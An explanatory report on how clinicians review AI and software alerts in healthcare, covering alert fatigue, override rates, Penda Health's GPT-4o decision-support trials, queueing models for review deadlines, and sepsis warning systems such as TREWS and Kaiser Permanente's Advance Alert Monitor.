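People who search for something rare miss it more often, even when it is in plain view. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared 50% of the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. One explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies suggest that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer.

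Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. In ordinary work, radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers, as many as 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The radiologists presumably knew the later session was a test, which may also have made them more careful.

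Checking AI output is a similar search. If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 16% of the errors, 16 errors per 1,000 outputs get through. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers miss 30% of the errors, three get through. Patients are still much safer with the better system, but reviewers contribute less to their safety.

This is an argument for selective review, because a good routing rule makes errors less rare among the outputs a reviewer sees. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs a day, 4% of all outputs are wrong, compared with 20% of those sent to reviewers at the high cut-off.

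### Override rates for drug alerts

Most of the evidence on how reviewers handle many flags comes from older software that warns prescribers about allergies, drug interactions and doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In each study, assessors judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

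| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The ranges are too wide for an average to be useful. They do show that two hospitals can both have high override rates even though most of the decisions are sound at one and poor at the other.

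Clinicians override many alerts even after unimportant ones have been screened out. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and considered 68% of those overrides appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

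*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among other prescribers. The difference may be due to fatigue, or doctors who often prescribe these drugs may feel more confident about them. If they do, that confidence was often misplaced, since only 29% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate, and the share was slightly lower among the prescribers who overrode most often.

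### Acceptance as reminders accumulate

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is that clinicians are overloaded with alerts and cannot pick out the useful ones, in which case hospitals should send fewer. The other is that clinicians become desensitised to a particular alert over time, in which case hospitals should change its appearance or retire it.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, about things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. That is roughly three reminders per visit, plus a drug alert during most visits. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

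Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. The effect compounds, so a clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague would be about half as likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

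The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no clear difference. Clinicians also did not generally tire of new reminders. The centres introduced six during the study, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder that probably became less necessary as patients got the vaccine elsewhere. These results fit overload better than desensitisation. But Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians do seem to tire of some alerts.

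The 30% figure compares clinicians with one another, so removing one reminder per visit might not raise a hospital's acceptance rate by a matching amount. Ignoring reminders may also be a cause of repeats as well as a result of them, because an ignored reminder about an overdue test is likely to reappear at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload, perhaps because their patients differed in ways the records did not capture.

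### Why an override rate cannot measure fatigue

Two wards can have the same override rate even if clinicians on only one of them read the alerts. Suppose each ward receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct, and clinicians override 900, a rate of 90%. On the first ward, they read every alert and override only the 900 wrong ones. On the second, they click at random and override 90 correct alerts and 810 wrong ones.

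An override doesn't always mean that the clinician rejected the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The two most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did as they said, they rejected the advice in only about 37% of all alerts.

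People under pressure may pick whatever reason closes the alert window. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One doctor said, "So you just choose something that makes sense," and one compared clearing alerts to a game of whack-a-mole.

Response time is no better as a measure. Some of the doctors dismissed certain alerts almost at once but still found them useful, because a glance was enough to prompt a thought. A fast response can therefore come from an attentive doctor. Others said that reading alerts and answering them properly wore them out, so a slow response can come from a doctor who is exhausted.

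Override counts can miss alert fatigue. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately switched alarms off, which leaves no overrides to count. A hospital would learn more from the share of correct flags that clinicians dismiss and the share of wrong ones they accept. Measuring either share takes far more work than counting overrides, because someone has to review a sample of cases and decide which flags were correct.

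### Penda Health's traffic lights

Penda Health's clinics in Kenya have produced an unusually full record of how clinicians respond to a language model's flags in daily work. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, said her team may see five or six patients an hour (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

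In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. In 62% of them, the clinician had changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and clinicians had fully or partly adopted them in 67 of those consultations (58%). When the clinician's own notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led to a full or partial correction only 22% of the time.

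Those figures more likely reflect how adoption was measured than a preference among clinicians for bad advice over good. In the study's audit of the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored that advice and left the notes unchanged would seem to have adopted it. The reviewers found no patients who had come to harm as a result.

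The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. The model checks the record and returns green, yellow or red, and the clinician has to stop and look only if the result is red.

This system has no numerical cut-off. Penda wrote definitions and examples of each colour into the prompt, and it adjusts the levels by rewriting that text. Early versions gave too many reds for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable things to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics work, so Penda made the standard more lenient while keeping red for missing vital signs. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged children's records with no blood pressure reading, which Penda does not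 routinely take.

Testers found that acknowledging a red alert could trigger a check of the next field while the clinician was still filling it in, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed this loop before it studied the tool.

Even so, the alerts changed little at first. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. For comparison, the model also checked the records of clinicians who could not see its alerts. In the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red. This was partly because the model often answered too slowly and red alerts did not reliably appear on screen. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw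 them.

Penda then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Colleagues coached one another, and each clinician could see how their rate of unresolved reds compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The share of visits that began with a red also fell with the tool, from 45% to 35%, but remained at 45–50% in the comparison group.

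A more lenient prompt can't explain the gap, because the same model checked both groups. Clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes or to write notes the model wouldn't flag, and probably did some of both. Even at 35%, a clinician seeing five or six patients an hour would get a red flag about twice an hour.

### Fewer errors on paper

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool graded a random sample of 5,666 records. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

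These effects are large, but there are some reasons for caution. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians graded written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the gain could come from better note-taking. When two physicians graded the same record, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Visits also took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

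The grades also show how informative the colours were. The table gives the share of records with an error, grouped by the last colour the model returned or would have returned.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Red was a meaningful warning for diagnosis and treatment, but the colour was uninformative for tests. The bottom row is the most worrying, because a clinician who took a green tick as approval of the treatment would have been wrong a third of the time.

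### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool to test whether it improved patient outcomes. They followed each patient for 14 days and recorded a treatment failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

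It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The difference was not statistically significant.

The raw failure rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI. This can happen because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure describes the adjusted odds, and the AI group had eight more failures than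 the control group.

The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Its designers planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The written records improved, as they had in 2025, but nobody has yet shown that this helps patients.

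An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and did not follow it in 23.2%.

Clinicians ignored 232 of the 1,000 alerts (23%), which is a very low override rate by the standards of drug alerts, yet the panel thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions were unjustified. At least 484 of those unjustified decisions therefore came after clinicians had followed the advice at least in part. If Penda counted only ignored alerts, it would miss most of the decisions the panel objected to.

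So few of these alerts were wrong that false alarms can't be the main reason. Correct advice isn't always worth an interruption. Njeri said she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. In the 2025 study, some clinicians wrote their notes late, by which time the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine and reopening the decision would have been awkward. The trial also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas Penda had coached clinicians heavily during the earlier study.

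All this work used GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that alone would not persuade clinicians to act on it.

### How more review can catch fewer errors

The earlier example of a system with 1,000 outputs a day, 40 of them wrong, assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that the hospital has a fixed team with ten hours a day for reviews. The team can spend six minutes on each of 100 outputs, two minutes on each of 300, or one minute on each of 600. As it reads more outputs, the share that are wrong falls from 20% to 6%. Suppose also that the team catches 80%, 65% and 45% of the errors it receives in these three cases. As before, the last two columns of the table add the number of reviews to the harm from missed errors.

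| Reviews | Errors sent for review | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost if a missed error equals 10 reviews | Total cost if a missed error equals 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 24 | 340 | 2,500 |
| 300 | 32 | 65% | 21 | 19 | 490 | 2,200 |
| 600 | 38 | 45% | 17 | 23 | 830 | 2,900 |

When a missed error is as bad as 100 reviews, the best choice is 300 reviews with these reviewers, compared with 600 if reviewers were perfect. No harm ratio could justify going from 300 to 600, because the team would do twice as many reviews and let four more errors through. Going from 100 to 300 takes 40 extra reviews for each additional error caught, compared with 17 if reviewers were perfect.

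The reversal occurs only if the team catches less than about 55% of the errors at 600 reviews, the rate at which it would match what it catches at 300. Rarity alone probably would not push detection that low. In the laboratory, people missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%, so with 6% of outputs wrong, the miss rate might fall in between. Haste or fatigue would have to account for the rest of the drop. But a detection rate of 45% is not implausibly low. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught only a third of the errors, although more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

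In the formula for an imperfect reviewer's cut-off, C/(s × H), s is the share of errors the reviewer catches and is treated as fixed. If s falls when a lower cut-off gives reviewers more flags, the hospital has to measure s at several workloads before it can choose a cut-off.

### Automation bias at ordinary workloads

Few studies have measured automation bias at the volume of flags that clinicians handle in ordinary work. In most of the experiments with planted errors, about one in six to one in two outputs were wrong, and each participant saw at most a few dozen cases. The drug-alert studies have realistic volumes, but they mostly measure how often clinicians reject alerts and provide little evidence on how often they accept wrong ones. Evans and colleagues planted cases in radiologists' real work, but they tested whether the radiologists found cancers, not whether wrong AI advice misled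 them.

Two field studies come closer. The review of Penda's first version put the share of harmful advice that clinicians took at 58%, which is probably too high. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists found fewer cancers than expected among mammograms tagged normal, though chance could just about explain the gap.

In the randomised trial in Kenya, the panel found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts among the 1,000, too few to measure precisely how often clinicians follow bad alerts. If clinicians had followed half of the 42, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Researchers have to examine more output from a better AI to learn how clinicians handle its mistakes, because it makes fewer of them.

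### Remedies

Tiers such as Penda's reserve interruptions for the most serious flags. They work only while the top tier stays small, and 35% of visits starting with a red is too many to call small. Software can also take more of the patient's situation into account before it interrupts. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) cite a study in which kidney alerts tailored in this way led to fewer inappropriate overrides. They also note that research on AI-based decision support comes mostly from single sites.

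A simple way to reduce the number of flags is to retire weak alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after it retired the irrelevant ones. That doesn't prove that the pharmacists paid more attention. Suppose they had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%, without changing their behaviour. The hospital would still have spared them 500 pointless interruptions.

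Repeated alerts are a good place to start reducing the number of flags. In the New York records, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert also overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. A hospital could suppress these repeats and lose almost no accepted alerts, provided the alert returned when something relevant changed, such as the patient's kidney function. Suppressing repeated reminders would lose more, because clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time still accepted about 12% of the later ones.

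Penda's coaching seems to have worked, but a clinician whose manager tracks unresolved red alerts has a reason to follow an alert that is wrong, or to reword the notes until it disappears. A fairer score would also give credit for rejecting bad advice, but someone would again have to decide which advice was bad.

Planted test cases could supply that information. A hospital would occasionally add an output with a known error to the review queue, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and record whether the reviewer caught it. The hospital would need a reliable way to remove the output before it could affect patient care. It would also need a fair number of planted errors, because if reviewers caught 65% of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 78%.

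Test cases may also keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Detection improved only when people were given short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so a hospital that tried them should expect its reviewers to reject more good outputs.

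The most direct remedy is to limit how many flags each reviewer handles, but the evidence doesn't yet establish what the limit should be. Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits per year, but yearly totals don't show the effect of a single rushed hour. A limit also requires more staff if the hospital still wants every flag answered. In the example, adding a second team would mean each team handled 300 of the 600 reviews. If both caught 65% of the errors, they would find about 25 of the 38 instead of 17. That is probably optimistic, because each team would have more time per output, but only about one output in 16 would still contain an error.

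## How escalation deadlines work and why they fail

Patients wait when flags arrive faster than clinicians can answer them. An escalation deadline is meant to limit that wait. But a hospital can meet its deadline on almost every case and still treat patients late, because the deadline often covers only part of the delay.

### From detection to treatment

An alert leads to treatment in five steps. The system detects a problem, a clinician receives the alert, opens it and decides what to do, and staff carry out the decision. In this invented example, a patient with sepsis loses time at every step.

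| Time | Event | Step completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A nurse takes blood | – |
| 10:00 | The system calculates a score above the cut-off | Detection |
| 10:05 | The alert reaches the doctor's inbox | Notice |
| 10:40 | The doctor opens it | Opening |
| 10:50 | The doctor decides that the patient has sepsis | Decision |
| 11:50 | A nurse gives antibiotics | Action |

If the deadline allows an hour from notice to decision, the hospital records a decision made in 45 minutes as a success, even though the patient got antibiotics almost three hours after the blood test.

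Detection can be slow even with a good model. When Kaiser Permanente piloted its warning system at two hospitals, clinicians saw new scores every six hours, according to *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020). A patient who got worse at a random moment would have waited three hours on average for the next score. Kaiser Permanente later switched to hourly scores.

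A notice may have to pass through both software and people before it reaches a clinician. In a trial of Google's mammography AI, reported in *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), the software emailed a study coordinator, who then told a radiologist. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain in San Francisco, where a technical fault once delayed a notice until the next morning. Staff may also leave an alert unanswered after it arrives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023.

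Sometimes no clinician is responsible for an alert. *More of a digital age* describes nurses at two American cancer centres who answer alerts generated by patients' symptom questionnaires. When a clinician left, the software could not update itself and managers could not move all of that person's alerts to a colleague at once, so it kept producing alerts for patients with no active clinician. Nurses also had to close each alert in two places. No AI was involved, but an AI alert sent to the same inbox would have the same problems.

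*Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* recommends giving every alert a visible status: acknowledged, assessed, escalated, resolved, or deferred with a reason. It also suggests measuring the time from alert to bedside reassessment, the overnight response, and the share of alerts that nobody closes. The last figure matters because average response times usually leave out alerts that never got a response.

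### What the system does when time runs out

A system that reaches its deadline without an answer can release the output, hold it, or pass it to someone else.

Releasing the output makes sense if further waiting would do more harm than an unchecked error. With p and H again standing for the probability and harm of an error, and D for the harm of waiting longer, release is better when

p × H < D

If an output has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error would be 100 times as bad as the extra wait, the expected harm from releasing it is twice the harm from holding it.

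The cases that time out may also be riskier than average. A busy reviewer may answer the easy cases first and leave the hard ones until the deadline passes, so a hospital that estimates p from all its outputs could set it too low. Automatic release at the deadline also lets a reviewer approve a case by doing nothing. Unless the log records time-outs separately, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer agreed with the output or never reviewed it.

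Holding an output until someone reviews it is reasonable for a draft reply to a routine question, or for a prescription renewal if the patient has plenty of tablets left. It is dangerous for a sepsis alert, because the patient goes untreated as if the alert had never appeared. Many warning systems hold alerts by default, perhaps without anyone having chosen this.

Passing the case on looks like the best of the three options, but it requires a second reviewer with time to spare. Unanswered cases tend to pile up when the whole department is busy, so they reach the second reviewer in bursts, when that person is busy too. If the second reviewer's deadline also ends in a transfer, a case could circulate without anyone deciding it, so the system must eventually either release the case or hold it.

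Google's mammography trial used a mild version of this default. A radiologist was supposed to read each flagged mammogram within 30 minutes, while the woman was still at the clinic. If no radiologist was free, Friedewald and colleagues returned the mammogram to the ordinary worklist. This happened to eight of the 131 women (about 6%) whom the AI flagged in the experimental group. They waited about as long as they would have without AI. A hospital can use this version only while it keeps its ordinary service running alongside the AI.

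### A queue with a 30-minute deadline

How many cases time out depends mostly on how close the reviewer is to full capacity. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour, and cases have to wait no more than 30 minutes. In the standard model of a queue with a single server, λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, and t is the deadline in hours. Then

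mean wait = λ ÷ [μ × (μ − λ)]

share waiting longer than t = (λ ÷ μ) × e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

With 8 cases an hour, the mean wait is 8 ÷ (10 × 2) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. The share that waits past the deadline is 0.8 × e^(−1), or 29%.

| Cases per hour | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 minutes | 2% |
| 6 | 9 minutes | 8% |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 29% |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 55% |
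| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 74% |

At 8 cases an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the shift, yet more than a quarter of cases miss the deadline. This happens because cases arrive unevenly, and idle time in a quiet period can't be used in the next rush. A manager who fills the idle time with one more case an hour will nearly double the share of late cases.

These figures measure the wait until the reviewer starts a case. If the deadline is for an answer, 37% of cases are late when 8 arrive per hour, and 61% when 9 do.

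In the model, cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, the reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary widely around a mean of six minutes. The reviewer does nothing else, and every case stays in the queue until someone reviews it. The last of these assumptions fits a system that holds late cases. If the system releases them or passes them on, the queue gets shorter and fewer of the remaining cases are late.

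Real departments can do better or worse than this. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean wait would fall by half, to 12 minutes at 8 cases an hour. But a reviewer who loses a tenth of the shift to phone calls can handle only 9 cases an hour. If 8 cases still arrive each hour, the mean wait rises to 53 minutes and 54% of cases miss the deadline. The queue grows further if alerts come in clusters, as when a laboratory releases a batch of results.

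When two reviewers share a single queue that receives 16 cases an hour, each has the same workload as one reviewer handling 8 an hour alone, but the mean wait falls from 24 minutes to 11 and the share of late cases falls from 29% to 10%. This is because one reviewer can take new cases while the other is busy with a long one.

A small error in the cut-off can also make many more cases miss the deadline. Friedewald and colleagues chose a cut-off that would have flagged 14% of past mammograms at the same institution, but it flagged 29% of those in the trial. In the table, doubling the number of flags could mean an increase from 4 cases an hour to 8, which raises the share of late cases from 2% to 29%. The trial enrolled only 1,000 women over more than a year, so its radiologists never faced a queue like that.

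### TREWS and the three-hour mark

Johns Hopkins introduced a sepsis alert called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) at five hospitals. When it flags a patient, a physician or advanced practice provider can open a page in the record to see the system's analysis and enter whether the patient has sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers alerts from April 2018 to March 2020.

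| Time from alert to clinician's evaluation | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 16,768 | 53% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 6,214 | 20% |
| More than 3 hours | 5,261 | 17% |
| Never | 3,348 | 11% |

This is a very good response for a hospital alert system. Henry and colleagues cite earlier systems whose users responded to 6% to 45% of alerts. Even so, a strict three-hour deadline would have passed without a response for 27% of patients.

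Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. It was 1.12 hours shorter when a clinician entered any evaluation within three hours, including a dismissal. Both figures are adjusted for differences between patients.

The comparison can't establish that faster answers bring faster treatment, because its comparison group includes patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed as well as those whose alerts they left unanswered. A clinician who confirms sepsis has just decided that the patient probably needs antibiotics, while one who dismisses it has usually decided the opposite. Part of the 1.85 hours therefore reflects what clinicians believed about the patient, and they might have acted on those beliefs without an alert.

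The patients also differed, since clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if a patient with sepsis was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Such cases are harder to diagnose with or without software. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to answer in time, but they work under a standard sepsis protocol that promotes quick treatment. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may answer the alert while at the computer to order antibiotics. Statistical adjustment for age and recorded symptoms can't account for a suspicion that nobody recorded.

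Reports of lower mortality with TREWS need the same caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes them to a "prospective multisite trial", while *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies the research as a cohort study, which observes patients without assigning them to different care. Prompt confirmation may save lives, but the patients who received it may also have had sepsis that was easier to recognise.

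Clinicians can also respond promptly and be wrong. Henry and colleagues studied 2,463 patients with sepsis who had an evaluation within three hours and later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them (29%). Some dismissals may have been reasonable at the time, if the illness became clear only later, but a hospital that tracked only response times would count all 712 as successes.

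Clinicians were less likely to answer alerts within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, as would be expected if alerts wait in a queue. They were more likely to answer in time during the day shift, from 7 am to 3 pm.

### The remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente's warning system, the Advance Alert Monitor, sends its alerts to specially trained nurses at a remote centre instead of to the ward. They monitor the alerts day and night for 21 hospitals. When a patient's score reaches the cut-off, a remote nurse reads the chart and decides whether the risk looks real. If it does, the remote nurse calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician may start a rescue plan, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation.

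Rapid-response nurses in the Advance Alert Monitor programme have three hours to act on an alert. They have consistently met the programme's requirements more than 90% of the time, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The evidence is a standard phrase that they enter in the patient's record within the three hours. The phrase is reasonable proof that somebody responded, but weaker evidence that the assessment was good.

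Several features make this deadline easier to meet than most. The alert predicts trouble over the next 12 hours, so a response after three hours can still leave up to nine to act. The system produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or roughly six a day in a hospital with 210 ward patients. The rapid-response nurses have no regular patients to leave. The remote nurse later checks the chart to see whether the evaluation took place and follows up if it did not.

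This requires the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses at each hospital, which at 40 hours a week is exactly enough to keep one on duty around the clock. The remote nurses are an additional cost, which Kaiser Permanente can spread over 21 hospitals. Escobar acknowledges that many hospitals may not be able to do the same.

The programme's reported 16% lower mortality doesn't show that the deadline or the remote screening caused the difference. Escobar found no clinically significant differences in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so it is unclear what the nurses' calls changed at the bedside. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, and fewer went to intensive care. Escobar could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture as the cause.

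### Alerts that arrive after the clinician has noticed

A deadline is useful only if the alert comes early enough, and many sepsis alerts come too late. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first Epic model had an AUROC of 0.62 when only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis were counted. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness were also excluded.

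*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered two county emergency departments in 2023 and reported a median lead time of 0 minutes. At least half of the alerts it timed came at or after the onset of sepsis, and faster responses would not have made those alerts early.

The way developers define onset may be partly to blame. Many models learn to predict when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis based on failing organs. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert six hours before that onset would look impressive in a validation study but come an hour after the average time clinicians chose. The survey may exaggerate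 the gap, since people reading about sepsis cases are probably more alert to sepsis than a doctor busy with other patients.

Developers can also delay alerts. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins asked for changes to TREWS, and the version used at one hospital sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Waiting probably makes more of the alerts correct, but it uses up some of the time in which early treatment could help.

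Epic's second model seems to do better. Wong and colleagues measured how long its correct alerts came before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. The median lead was 7.1 hours at Michigan, 3.4 in Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. Dutta and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy when they used only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. But when they used only those made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they begin to worry, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. So the newer model still gets some of its accuracy from clinicians' suspicions.

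A hospital should compare these lead times with its own response times. At Emory, a team that took three hours to respond would see more than half of the correct alerts after clinicians had recognised the illness. At Michigan, the same team would be too late for somewhat more than a quarter. A three-hour deadline that suits Kaiser Permanente's 12-hour warnings could be nearly useless for a sepsis alert.

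### Moving flagged scans to the front of the queue

AI can also change the order in which clinicians read cases. A clinician still reads every case, but some patients have to wait longer unless the department has spare capacity.

The queue model shows how much longer. If f is the share of cases that go to the front, then

mean wait for flagged cases = (λ ÷ μ²) ÷ (1 − f × λ ÷ μ)

mean wait for other cases = wait for flagged cases ÷ (1 − λ ÷ μ)

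For the reviewer with 8 cases an hour, this gives:

| Share flagged | Mean wait if flagged | Mean wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 30% | 6 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 50% | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |

The average wait over all cases is 24 minutes in every row. Reordering only moves waiting time from some patients to others, which is worthwhile if the flags pick out the patients who most need speed. If the flagged 10% includes two-thirds of the cancers, the average wait for a patient with cancer falls from 24 minutes to about 12, although the third who are not flagged wait two minutes longer. Flagging 50% of cases is harder to justify, because patients whose cancers the AI misses then wait 16 minutes longer.

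In breast screening the waits are much longer. American clinics usually read mammograms in batches after the women have gone home, and a woman with a suspicious result has to return for further imaging and often again for a biopsy. Chung and colleagues tried to shorten the wait at a San Francisco hospital where 92% of patients have public insurance or none. The Mirai model scored 4,145 mammograms from December 2024 to June 2025. Its cut-off was meant to flag the 10% of women at highest risk, but it flagged 12.7%. On one or two days a week, flagged women could have their mammogram read immediately and any further imaging done the same day. On the other days, flagged women followed the usual path and served as controls.

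| Median time from mammogram to | Flagged, expedited | Flagged, control days | Not flagged, expedited days | Not flagged, control days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening result | 13 minutes | 192 minutes | 166 minutes | 153 minutes |
| Further imaging | 1.3 hours | 36 days | 37 days | 40 days |
| Biopsy | 20 days | 59 days | 46 days | 49 days |

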